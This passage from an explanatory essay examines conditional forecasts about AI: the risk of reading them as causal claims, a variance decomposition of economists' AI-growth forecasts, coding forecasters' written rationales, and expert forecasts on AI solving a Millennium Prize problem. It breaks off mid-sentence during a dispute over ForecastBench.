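### A condition is not a cause

People can easily mistake a conditional forecast for a causal claim. In the collaboration, the median concerned participant gave catastrophe an 18% chance if a certain set of AI regulations passed and a 28% chance if it didn't. Participants weren't asked how much risk the regulations would prevent, so the gap isn't an estimate that they would prevent about a third of it. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered everything the regulations' passage would reveal about the world, including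 how alarming AI had become by then.

A made-up case shows how misleading the causal reading can be. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and that a safety law would halve the risk of catastrophe either way. Lawmakers are much more likely to pass it if AI looks dangerous:

| | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 10% | 20% |
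| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 1% | 2% |

If the law passes, there is an 80% chance that AI is dangerous, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. If it doesn't pass, the risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.6%. A rational forecaster would therefore be more worried after the law passed, even though she knew the law had made everyone safer. A conditional market would give the same result.

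A conditional forecast can reflect what an event is evidence of as well as what it causes. This is usually no problem when the event is a high benchmark score, because people asking what the score would show want to know what it is evidence of, such as an ability to do original research. A legislator deciding how to vote on a law needs a forecast of the law's effects. She could ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the law passed, because the result of the toss would not be evidence of how dangerous AI was.

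### Rare conditions and distant outcomes

Forecasters have little reason to think hard about a condition that will probably fail. The trader who expected to gain 20 cents per share if A happened would expect to gain 10 cents on average if A had an even chance, but only 1.6 cents if it had an 8% chance. The market would also hold her 40 cents until it was clear whether A would happen. Few people will trade for so little, so one careless bet can move the price a long way. Scores have the same weakness, because a bad answer isn't penalized when the condition fails.

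Careless answers about rare events can also distort the choice of questions. The forecaster whose estimate would rise from 0.1% to 10% if AI shut people out of ordinary life produced a score of 25%. Answering 5% instead of 10% would have lowered the score to about 10%, and few people can reliably distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% chance for an event they consider almost impossible. McCaslin and colleagues judged the answer genuine rather than a typing error, but the question's place at the top of the 2030 list still depended on it.

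Organisers can pay more for accuracy when a rare condition is met. If A has an 8% chance of happening, multiplying the reward by 12.5 restores the usual incentive on average, though most forecasters will still get nothing. It is easier to avoid very rare conditions, as the interviewers tried to do with their 10% minimum, and to spend more time on fewer questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, because the interviews, question writing and surveys took so much work.

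Even when the condition is met, the outcome may be decades away. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction from AI together with four of the most informative events from the study. The series closes in July 2100, so most of today's forecasters will never learn their scores. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years, and nobody knows how accurately people forecast 75 years ahead.

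In 2030, once it is known which of the early events have happened, the institute could ask the same people for new estimates and compare them with their earlier conditional forecasts. As with Christiano's promised update, this would test consistency rather than accuracy. To test accuracy, researchers need outcomes that arrive soon. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, which end the same day. Success there would show that people can judge how much one event should change the forecast of another, but perhaps only in a game with thousands of earlier results to learn from.

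### One condition, several pictures

Two forecasters may imagine different events when they read the same condition, and each then gives a conditional forecast for the event she imagined. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that holds out against powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless program that meets the criteria on a technicality.

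This may explain the largest disagreement in the conditional trees study. If they learned that no AI by 2070 was both highly capable and aligned, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction risk by about half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the condition as a sign that highly capable AI might not exist at all. The experts were presumably thinking of AI that was capable but not aligned, which also satisfies the condition.

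Two forecasters can read a conditional question correctly and still give different answers. Suppose they agree that S has a 10% chance if AI resists shutdown mildly and a 60% chance if it does so severely. One thinks 80% of the cases that would count are mild, so her conditional forecast is 20%. The other thinks only 20% are mild, so hers is 50%. A survey would report a 30-point disagreement about the event's significance, even though they agree about what each kind of event would show.

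Question writers can find this out by asking forecasters what they expect to have happened if the question resolves Yes, or by splitting the condition into mild and severe versions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster can also use another person's breakdown of the problem and fill in her own probabilities. If the two forecasters above did this, they would see that they disagreed only about how common the mild cases were. But each split produces less likely conditions. If resistance to shutdown has a 10% chance, the first forecaster gives the severe version only 2%, and she has even less reason to think carefully about what would follow from it.

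## Is the disagreement about AI progress or its effects?

Researchers can also use conditional forecasts to measure how much of a group's disagreement is about what AI will be able to do and how much is about the effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Respondents forecast growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, first based on their own beliefs about AI, and then assuming in turn that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid.

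The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers had invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% of them finished. They had also invited well-known economists, including every Nobel laureate in economics, but only two of the well-known economists they invited are among the 69.

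The three scenarios expand on those that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all jobs of up to five days, and in the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it. An ability counts only if the AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than one. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice in 2030, which avoids the earlier confusion between probabilities and vote shares.

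On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in GDP, the value of everything the country produces:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
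| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists thought that AI able to outperform every freelance programmer would add about one percentage point to growth. That is a large increase for an economy, but small compared with their uncertainty. For the years to 2029, the typical economist's 80% range for growth was 1.0% to 4.0% overall and 1.2% to 5.5% in the rapid scenario. Growth of 3% would fall within both ranges, so nobody could tell from that figure alone which scenario had come true.

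### Four reasons why forecasts vary

Suppose we draw a growth rate from the beliefs of a whole group. We pick a forecaster at random, pick a scenario using her probabilities, and then pick a growth rate from the range she gave for that scenario. If we do this many times, the results will vary for four reasons:

- Uncertainty about growth: a forecaster doesn't know exactly what growth would be even if she knew the scenario.
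- Disagreement about growth: forecasters expect different growth in the same scenario.
- Uncertainty about the scenario: a forecaster doesn't know which scenario will happen.
- Disagreement about the scenario: forecasters give the rapid scenario different probabilities.

Karger and colleagues used the law of total variance to measure each of these as a share of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Under this law, if we sort numbers into groups, their total variance equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the groups' means. Grouping by scenario separates the variation in growth within scenarios from the variation between them. Applying the law again, with forecasters as the groups, separates uncertainty from disagreement.

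The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. It combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario because the survey asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast.

| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Mean growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
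| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

The average probability of rapid progress is 25%. A gives it four times as much probability as B does, so A's forecast gets 80% of the weight in the group's mean for rapid progress. That mean is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.6%. For slow or moderate progress, A's weight is 0.6 / 1.5, or 40%, and the mean is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4, or 2.24%. The two means differ by 5.36 percentage points, and the square of that difference is 28.73.

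Uncertainty about growth is the average of the forecasters' own variances, weighted by how likely each scenario is:

0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47

For disagreement about growth, we need the variance of the two forecasters' means inside each scenario. In the rapid scenario this is 0.8 × (8 − 7.6)² + 0.2 × (6 − 7.6)², which comes to 0.64. In the other scenario the same calculation gives 0.038. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives:

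0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 = 0.19

A forecaster who gives the rapid scenario a probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p) from not knowing which scenario will happen. This is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B, or 0.165 on average. Multiplying by the squared gap converts it into growth:

0.165 × 28.73 = 4.74

Disagreement about the scenario depends on how far apart the two probabilities are. Each is 0.15 from the average of 0.25, so their variance is 0.15², or 0.0225:

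0.0225 × 28.73 = 0.65

The four parts add up to 6.05. The table gives each part's share in this example, next to the results for the real economists. Labour force participation is the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Source of variation | Example | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
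| Disagreement about the outcome | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 78.4% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Disagreement accounts for less than half of the variation in the economists' forecasts. Of the disagreement in their 2030 growth forecasts, about 98% is about growth within a scenario and 2% is about which scenario will happen. For A and B, more than three quarters of the disagreement is about which scenario will happen, so the method doesn't automatically favour one answer.

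The economists' typical forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 58.3%, or 55.0% if AI progress was rapid, compared with about 62% when the survey ended. Disagreement within scenarios accounted for 39.7% of the variance in the economists' participation forecasts and 61.7% of the variance in the AI experts' forecasts.

### Why disagreement about AI progress counts for so little

The economists did disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. For the slow scenario, the cutoffs were 16.8% and 60%. But the measure of disagreement about the scenario is the variance of the forecasters' probabilities multiplied by the squared gap between the scenarios' means. It will be small if people expect similar growth in both scenarios, however much they disagree about AI.

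The published shares imply a gap of about one percentage point in growth for 2030, against 5.36 in the example. They also imply that the economists' probabilities for rapid progress had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The total variance was 2.23, so the last share is roughly:

0.08² × 1² / 2.23 = 0.3%

If the economists had been as divided about AI progress as A and B, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the share would still have been only about 1%. Even if half of them had been certain of rapid progress and the other half had ruled it out, this part of the variance would have been about 0.24, compared with 0.36 from their disagreement about growth within scenarios. Disagreement about AI progress therefore could not have been the larger source while the gap was one point. With the probabilities the economists actually gave, the gap would have to be about seven points for the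 two kinds of disagreement to be equal.

The small share therefore results largely from the economists' rough agreement that rapid progress would raise growth only modestly. They may still have disagreed about how fast AI would improve, but settling that question would do little to resolve their differences over growth.

### The case that the dispute is about AI

Public claims about AI and the economy usually combine a claim about AI progress with a claim about its effects. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on AI. According to the statement, which Axios printed in full, AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. An economist might refuse to sign because she doubts that AI will improve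 that much, or because she doubts that it would transform the economy even if it did.

The economist Tom Cunningham thinks most of the dispute is about AI progress. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he wrote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought people differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and less over its present effects, how quickly businesses would adopt it, or how easily its services could replace human ones. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), his notes from an October 2025 conference, lists five things the debate needs, three of which are a better theory, better measures and better models of AI capabilities.

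His evidence comes from published forecasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 of them with their assumptions. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add at most 0.71% to productivity over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He assumes that AI could help with 20% of tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, and that automating a task saves 27% of its labour costs. Near the other end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that machines will be able to do all work within 20 years, and their model gives growth of about 18% a year.

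Such a large difference in assumptions about AI makes Cunningham's explanation plausible. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also lists three questions that divide Acemoglu and Korinek, and the first is which jobs AI can automate.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of tasks explains only part of the gap. If 4.6% of tasks add 0.71%, by the same arithmetic all tasks would add about 15% over ten years. If automation also saved 100% of the labour costs instead of 27%, the gain would be about 57%, which is still less than 5% a year. The rest of the gap to 18% comes from Korinek and Suh's economic model, in which abundant machines replace scarce workers, so a shortage of labour no longer limits output.

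Cunningham could fairly reply that Acemoglu's formula is meant for small changes, and that Acemoglu might use a different one if he expected machines to do everything. We can't tell from the published figures whether he would. An author who expects modest AI progress normally publishes a growth forecast for that case, so beliefs about AI progress and beliefs about its effects vary together across papers. Separating them requires asking the same person what would happen under several assumptions about AI, as the survey did.

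People who accept the same assumption about AI can also disagree about the economics. In *The Great Inflection*, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debate what would happen to growth once AI could do most of the thinking that people now do for a living. They share that premise but disagree about how likely growth would be to break with its past rates. One debate can't show how common this kind of disagreement is.

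### Testing the two explanations

If Cunningham is right about the economists in the survey, those who think rapid progress is more likely should also forecast higher growth. They do, but the relationship is weak. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median growth forecast of 2.6% for the years to 2029, compared with 2.2% for the others. The middle half of the forecasts covered almost the same range in both groups, from 2.0% to 3.0% in one and from 2.0% to 2.9% in the other.

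The economists who thought rapid AI progress more likely had a median forecast of 60.0% for labour force participation in 2050, two points higher than the other economists. This is the opposite of what one would expect from their views on progress, since every group in the survey expected faster AI progress to push people out of the labour force.

Sorting the economists by the effects they expect makes a larger difference. Those who expected growth of at least 5% in the rapid scenario had a median participation forecast of 53.3% for 2050, against 60.0% for the rest. These are overall forecasts, which don't assume that rapid progress happens. The comparison is a little unfair to Cunningham, because it compares the most extreme quarter of the economists with everyone else, whereas the other comparison splits them roughly in half. The extreme quarter also included only 15 people.

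Economists and AI experts also had almost the same view of AI in 2030 but disagreed considerably about its effect on the economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper, economists gave a combined 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress, and AI experts gave 62%. In the rapid scenario, however, the AI experts expected economic growth of 5.3% by 2050, while the economists expected 3.5%.

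A shorter version of the survey went to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both groups. This is about what the formula predicts, because with a one-point gap in growth between the scenarios, ten extra points of probability should raise expected growth by only 0.1 points. The two groups contained different people, though, and no economist answered both before and after changing their mind about AI.

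This evidence favours Karger and colleagues' view for the people they surveyed. It is weaker evidence against Cunningham's claim about the whole debate, because his list includes a model that produces growth of 30% a year, and few people with such expectations took part. The researchers accept that their sample and scenarios may have missed the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. They also capped growth at 10% when they combined the forecasts, so that a few very high numbers wouldn't dominate the variance. If economists and the most optimistic technologists disagree mainly about AI progress, a survey with few such technologists and a 10% cap would be poorly suited to detecting it.

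### What else counts as disagreement about effects

The scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030, but some of the forecasts are for 2050. Two economists could agree about AI in 2030 and about the effects of any given AI, and still disagree about how much AI will improve over the next 20 years. The method would count this as disagreement about effects. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% of the variance in participation in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050. People can also disagree more about distant years for reasons unrelated to AI. A survey could separate disagreement about later AI progress from disagreement about its effects by describing what AI can do in 2045 and asking about the economy at that time.

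Most of the disagreement also comes from outside the rapid scenario. Of the 39.7%, only 7.4 points come from economists' different expectations for that scenario, and 32.2 come from the slow and moderate ones. For growth in 2030, the figures are 5.6 and 10.5. Economists who disagree about retirement or immigration will give different forecasts in every scenario, and the totals include these differences too. The abstract by Karger and colleagues attributes the disagreement mainly to "different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI systems". That wording is too strong for a measure that includes disagreement about the economy in general.

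The rapid scenario contributes less partly because it has only a 14% chance. Adjusting for that, the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.5 points otherwise, so they disagreed more about a world with very capable AI. The difference was smaller for participation in 2050, about 4.9 points compared with 4.1. It would be more informative to measure how much each economist's forecast changes between the slow and rapid scenarios, and how much those changes vary among economists. An economist who expects low immigration, for example, would lower both forecasts by the same amount, so the effect would cancel out.

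As with the earlier panel's scenarios, respondents may have pictured different things when they read the same description. Each description combines research, programming, creative work and robots, so one person may imagine brilliant software with clumsy robots while another imagines robots that can do any factory job. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small. They report that people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

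Three scenarios are also a coarse scale. The rapid scenario includes both AI that barely qualifies and AI far beyond that point, just as mild and severe cases of an AI resisting shutdown fall into one category.

Merging slow and moderate progress loses information too, but we can estimate how much. Suppose all the economists give rapid progress a 10% chance and agree that growth would be 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, the actual medians. Half of them give slow progress a 17% chance and the other half give it 60%. Outside the rapid scenario, the first group would expect growth of about 2.5% and the second about 2.2%. They disagree only about AI, but the method would count the difference as disagreement about growth. That difference would make up a little under 1% of the total variance, about three times the 0.3% that the paper reports for disagreement about the scenario,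 but still small next to 16.1%.

The survey may also have made respondents' views of AI progress more similar. Before giving their own probabilities, respondents saw the 2025 expert panel's averages, which were 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47.4%. The match could be a coincidence, and their averages for the other scenarios were well away from the panel's. But if seeing the panel's averages moved respondents towards the same numbers, it reduced the variance of their probabilities and therefore the measured disagreement about AI.

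### The answers that didn't fit together

The researchers used each person's ranges for growth overall and for growth in the rapid scenario to calculate the implied range for the other scenarios. They had to discard some forecasts because this calculation gave a negative variance, which is impossible.

An economist might give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 5% growth if it happens, while forecasting 2.5% growth overall with a standard deviation of 1 point, and so a variance of 1. To average 2.5%, she must expect about 1.4% growth without rapid progress. The two scenarios are then about 3.6 points apart, and uncertainty about which will happen contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 3.6², or about 2.7, which is more than her stated total. The analysis leaves her out because she forgot to make her overall range wide enough to include the rapid scenario.

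But this economist also thinks AI progress matters a great deal for growth. People who expect a large gap between the scenarios are more likely to fail the check, so removing those who fail probably makes the scenarios look less important than the full group believed. Asking these respondents to widen their overall ranges would have kept their views in the results. The researchers did ask experts to correct several other kinds of inconsistency, but those checks used only the middle forecasts.

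It isn't clear how many economists this affected. The main text puts the share of discarded answers at 11% to 21%, depending on the question and the year, while the appendix puts it at 5.7% to 15.6%, including 7.0% for growth in 2030 and 8.1% for participation in 2050. Neither range is high enough to make a reversal of the main result likely. The problem is more serious for other groups. The appendix gives 22.2% for the AI experts' growth forecasts for 2030 and 41.8% for the public's participation forecasts for 2050.

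### From a test score to an ability

The survey separates AI's abilities from their economic effects, but it doesn't separate benchmark scores from abilities. Its scenarios describe jobs that AI can do reliably and cheaply, and an expert panel would judge in 2030 which scenarios had come true. Someone who wants to know what a benchmark's fall means for growth has to know both how much they can infer about AI's abilities from the fall and how much those abilities would change the economy.

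Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects it to add one percentage point to growth. She also thinks a certain benchmark is three times as likely to fall if progress is rapid as if it isn't. When the benchmark falls, her probability of rapid progress rises to about 33%, but her growth forecast rises by only 0.2 points. Forecaster A, who expects rapid progress to add six points, would go from 40% to 67% with the same likelihood ratio, and A's growth forecast would rise by 1.6 points.

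The survey can detect this difference because it asks what each person expects in each scenario. But another economist might think developers had trained their systems for the benchmark, so her likelihood ratio would be one and its fall wouldn't change her growth forecast. If she had started with the same probabilities and growth forecasts as the first economist, the two would have given identical answers throughout the eight-hour survey. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to name a benchmark and ask both economists for their scenario probabilities again, this time assuming it had fallen.

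## Rationale coding: what forecasters' reasons reveal

Those two economists might have revealed their disagreement if researchers had asked them in the survey to write down what they thought of the benchmark. Rationale coding means sorting written reasons into defined categories so that researchers can count them and compare them with the forecasts.

### From reasons to counts

A researcher first collects a written reason with each forecast. She reads a sample of them and drafts a codebook, which is a list of categories, or codes. Each code has a definition, an example that counts and a near miss that doesn't. Four codes would help to separate a forecaster's view of when a benchmark will fall from her view of what its fall would show:

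| Code | What a forecaster might write | What the reason affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the criteria literally | "The organisers take two years to confirm a result." | The date on which the question resolves |
| Doubts that the test measures the ability | "These problems need only known techniques." | How much the fall should change beliefs |
| Expects special training for the test | "Every company will practise for this." | Both: an earlier date and weaker evidence |
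| Expects slow use afterwards | "Hospitals will need ten years to adopt it." | The effects on the economy, not the date |

A rationale can get several codes or none. Two coders label every rationale independently, preferably without seeing the forecasts, because someone who knows that a forecaster answered 95% may read optimism into a neutral sentence. The researcher then checks how well the coders agree. Suppose they apply the second code to 100 rationales:

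| | Coder 2 applies the code | Coder 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 applies the code | 20 | 10 |
| Coder 1 doesn't | 5 | 65 |

They agree on 85 of the 100, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Coder 1 applies the code to 30% of the rationales and Coder 2 to 25%. If they did so at random, both would apply it 7.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.25) and neither would 52.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.75), so they would agree on 60%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

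kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, many researchers accept values above about 0.6. Correcting for chance matters most for rare codes. If two coders each applied a code to four of 100 rationales and overlapped on only one, they would agree on 94 of the 100, but kappa would be just 0.22. When kappa is low, the researcher rewrites the definitions and tries them on new rationales.

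The last step is to relate the codes to the forecasts, for example by comparing the median date among people who doubt the test with that among everyone else. A missing code is hard to interpret, because a forecaster may leave out a reason that she rejects, has never heard of or thinks too obvious to mention. Longer rationales also have room for more reasons. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 25% of the experts' rationales and 47% of the superforecasters' were longer than 100 words. A simple count could therefore make superforecasters look more worried about a benchmark just because they wrote more.

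### What the expert panel wrote

The panel's first three surveys in 2025 produced 1.7 million words of rationales. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts and superforecasters wrote a little over 600,000 of those words, so members of the public wrote nearly two thirds.

People and language models together scored the rationales for quality, and the institute gave prizes for the best. It keeps the scoring criteria secret so that panellists can't write to please the judges. Sorting the rationales by content is a separate task, and people did at least some of it. In an interview, the institute's Matt Reynolds mentions that Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the paper, had analysed the panel's rationales. The published analyses contrast people who gave high forecasts with people who gave low ones, using words such as "many" and "a few" where a coding study would give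 percentages and a kappa.

The institute came closest to formal coding with two open questions. It asked panellists to name the main cognitive limitations of AI and sorted their answers into seven categories, such as made-up facts and poor long-term memory. In the next survey, panellists forecast what share of the panel would call each limitation serious at the end of 2030. The institute warned them that reasonable people might disagree with its sorting.

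Forecasters who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress often disagreed about whether a trend would last. On the FrontierMath benchmark, people with high forecasts pointed to recent jumps in scores and to the gains from letting models compute for longer. People with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over, that good training data was scarce, or that language models were the wrong kind of system. Some also doubted that companies would stay interested in mathematics. One wrote that scores after 2028 would depend entirely on whether the leading laboratories thought improving on this benchmark was worth the money.

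People also drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One expert thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress, while another called the progress of the past three years "qualitatively immense". Better definitions wouldn't settle this difference. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that differing definitions of AGI explain only some of the disagreement about dates, since people in the same organisation with the same data still hold very different views.

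Forecasters' reasons are most useful when they reverse the apparent meaning of a number. One question asked what percentage of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, meaning that their abstracts contained an AI-related keyword. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's own report on that survey, found that a significant proportion of forecasters gave low numbers because they thought abstracts would be a poor guide to AI use. One expected AI to become so common that researchers would not mention it, just as they don't mention using a computer. Anyone who averaged the forecasts to measure confidence in AI would have mistaken that person's low number for doubt.

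Forecasters can also make the same forecast for different reasons. In the panel's fourth survey, the typical expert expected AI companies to become more valuable per employee. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attributed high valuations to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. Only the first group expects a crash at some point.

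Forecasters' reasons can also show that a question is flawed. The institute dropped a question about the share of lesson time that American pupils would spend with AI tutoring tools because forecasters had read it in opposing ways. Without their reasons, the difference in their forecasts would have looked like ordinary disagreement about schools.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September that year, the panel forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. These are the answers of 277 experts:

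| Deadline (end of year) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

A quarter of the experts therefore thought success by 2040 fairly unlikely, and another quarter thought it very likely. Some of this disagreement was about AI. People with high forecasts cited the olympiad gold medals, progress on FrontierMath and the fact that proofs can be checked. The reason they gave most often was a hint in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was within a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Later press reports identified that problem as Navier–Stokes, which is about the equations of fluid flow. People with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. They thought the problems needed new concepts, and a mathematician among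 them wrote that AI's pattern matching didn't extend to that kind of creativity.

The rest of the gap came from how forecasters read the question. People with high forecasts tended to take "substantially assist" to mean any real acceleration of a mathematician's work. People with low forecasts tended to have in mind the stricter resolution criteria, which require a majority of five specialists to agree that AI's part of the solution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

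They also paid more attention to the word "solve". The question resolves on credible reports by the Clay institute that someone has found a solution. Mayland, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, took this to mean that a solution must meet the conditions for the prize: publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. For the Poincaré conjecture, the wait was more than seven years. On this reading, only a solution published by the end of 2025 could count by the end of 2027, so he gave that deadline 2%. But he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both well above the median. The criteria don't mention the prize or the two years, so another careful reader could decide that an announcement by the institute is enough.

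A forecast of 20% for 2030 could come from either of these people:

| | Chance that AI helps to solve a problem in time | Chance that the Clay institute then confirms it by the deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster X | 60% | 1 in 3 | 20% |
| Forecaster Y | 20% | certain | 20% |

X is three times as confident in AI as Y. The code "reads the criteria literally" would distinguish them, and a researcher could then ask X for a forecast without the waiting period. Mayland made the general point that 100 people may forecast 100 different questions if the wording is loose. He also noted that forecasters don't all have the same information. Someone who had never seen Hassabis's remark would leave it out of their rationale, and so would someone who had read it and thought it worthless.

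### After the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, fourteen months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge wrote in a statement that he had discovered it "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

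The proof counts heavily against one group of reasons for low forecasts. Many forecasters had written that language models couldn't do this kind of work and that AI would need "entirely new architectures". One had quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about any of the problems. Another had treated 60% as a ceiling because perhaps nobody could solve the problems. People with high forecasts had expected better language models to be enough if they had human partners and tools such as Lean, and that is how the proof came about. One had picked out the Riemann hypothesis as a good candidate, comparing it to the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s with a computer check too long to do by hand.

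The remark about DeepMind is harder to score. Williams reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. Forecasters who had relied on Hassabis were therefore right about the problem and only a couple of months off on the date, but a different company solved it first. They would get full credit if scored on the outcome, but less from a coder who compared their reasons with events.

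Whether AI's help with the Riemann hypothesis was "substantial" depends on which part of the work the five specialists consider. According to Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No person could have written 17 million lines of Lean, so the finished proof surely depended on AI. It is less certain that Alpöge needed Claude to find the central idea. The specialists would probably still judge the help substantial, since the criteria require only a judgment of what is likely, but broad and strict readers of the criteria had reason to disagree.

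The argument about the Clay institute's rules is unresolved. If the prize conditions apply, neither the Riemann proof nor OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution can count by the end of 2027, because both appeared in the second half of 2026. To count by the end of 2030, a solution would have to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028. That may be difficult for the Riemann proof. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

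The scoring could therefore reward the wrong people. If the 2027 question resolves No, Mayland's 2% will receive a Brier penalty of 0.0004, while an expert who answered 45% because she expected AI to solve a problem by then will receive 0.20, even though she would have been right about the mathematics. Someone who answered 2% because he thought AI hopeless at mathematics would receive the same low penalty as Mayland, and readers could distinguish the two only by their written reasons.

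The proof also doesn't show who was right about the olympiad. People with high forecasts took the gold medals as evidence that AI would soon do research, while people with low forecasts replied, much as Litt did, that contest problems are too unlike research. The proof came 16 months after the medals, but a single case like this fits both views.

### The ForecastBench dispute

The institute also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests how accurately AI systems predict real events. Its questions are about things that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In the panel's fifth survey, forecasters predicted the year an AI system would beat the benchmark's superforecaster score. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

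On 23 February 2026, the institute summarised this in a blog post that called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It argued that many of those who gave early dates also thought that beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much, and that the institute had left their reasons out of the post. It quoted these from the full report:

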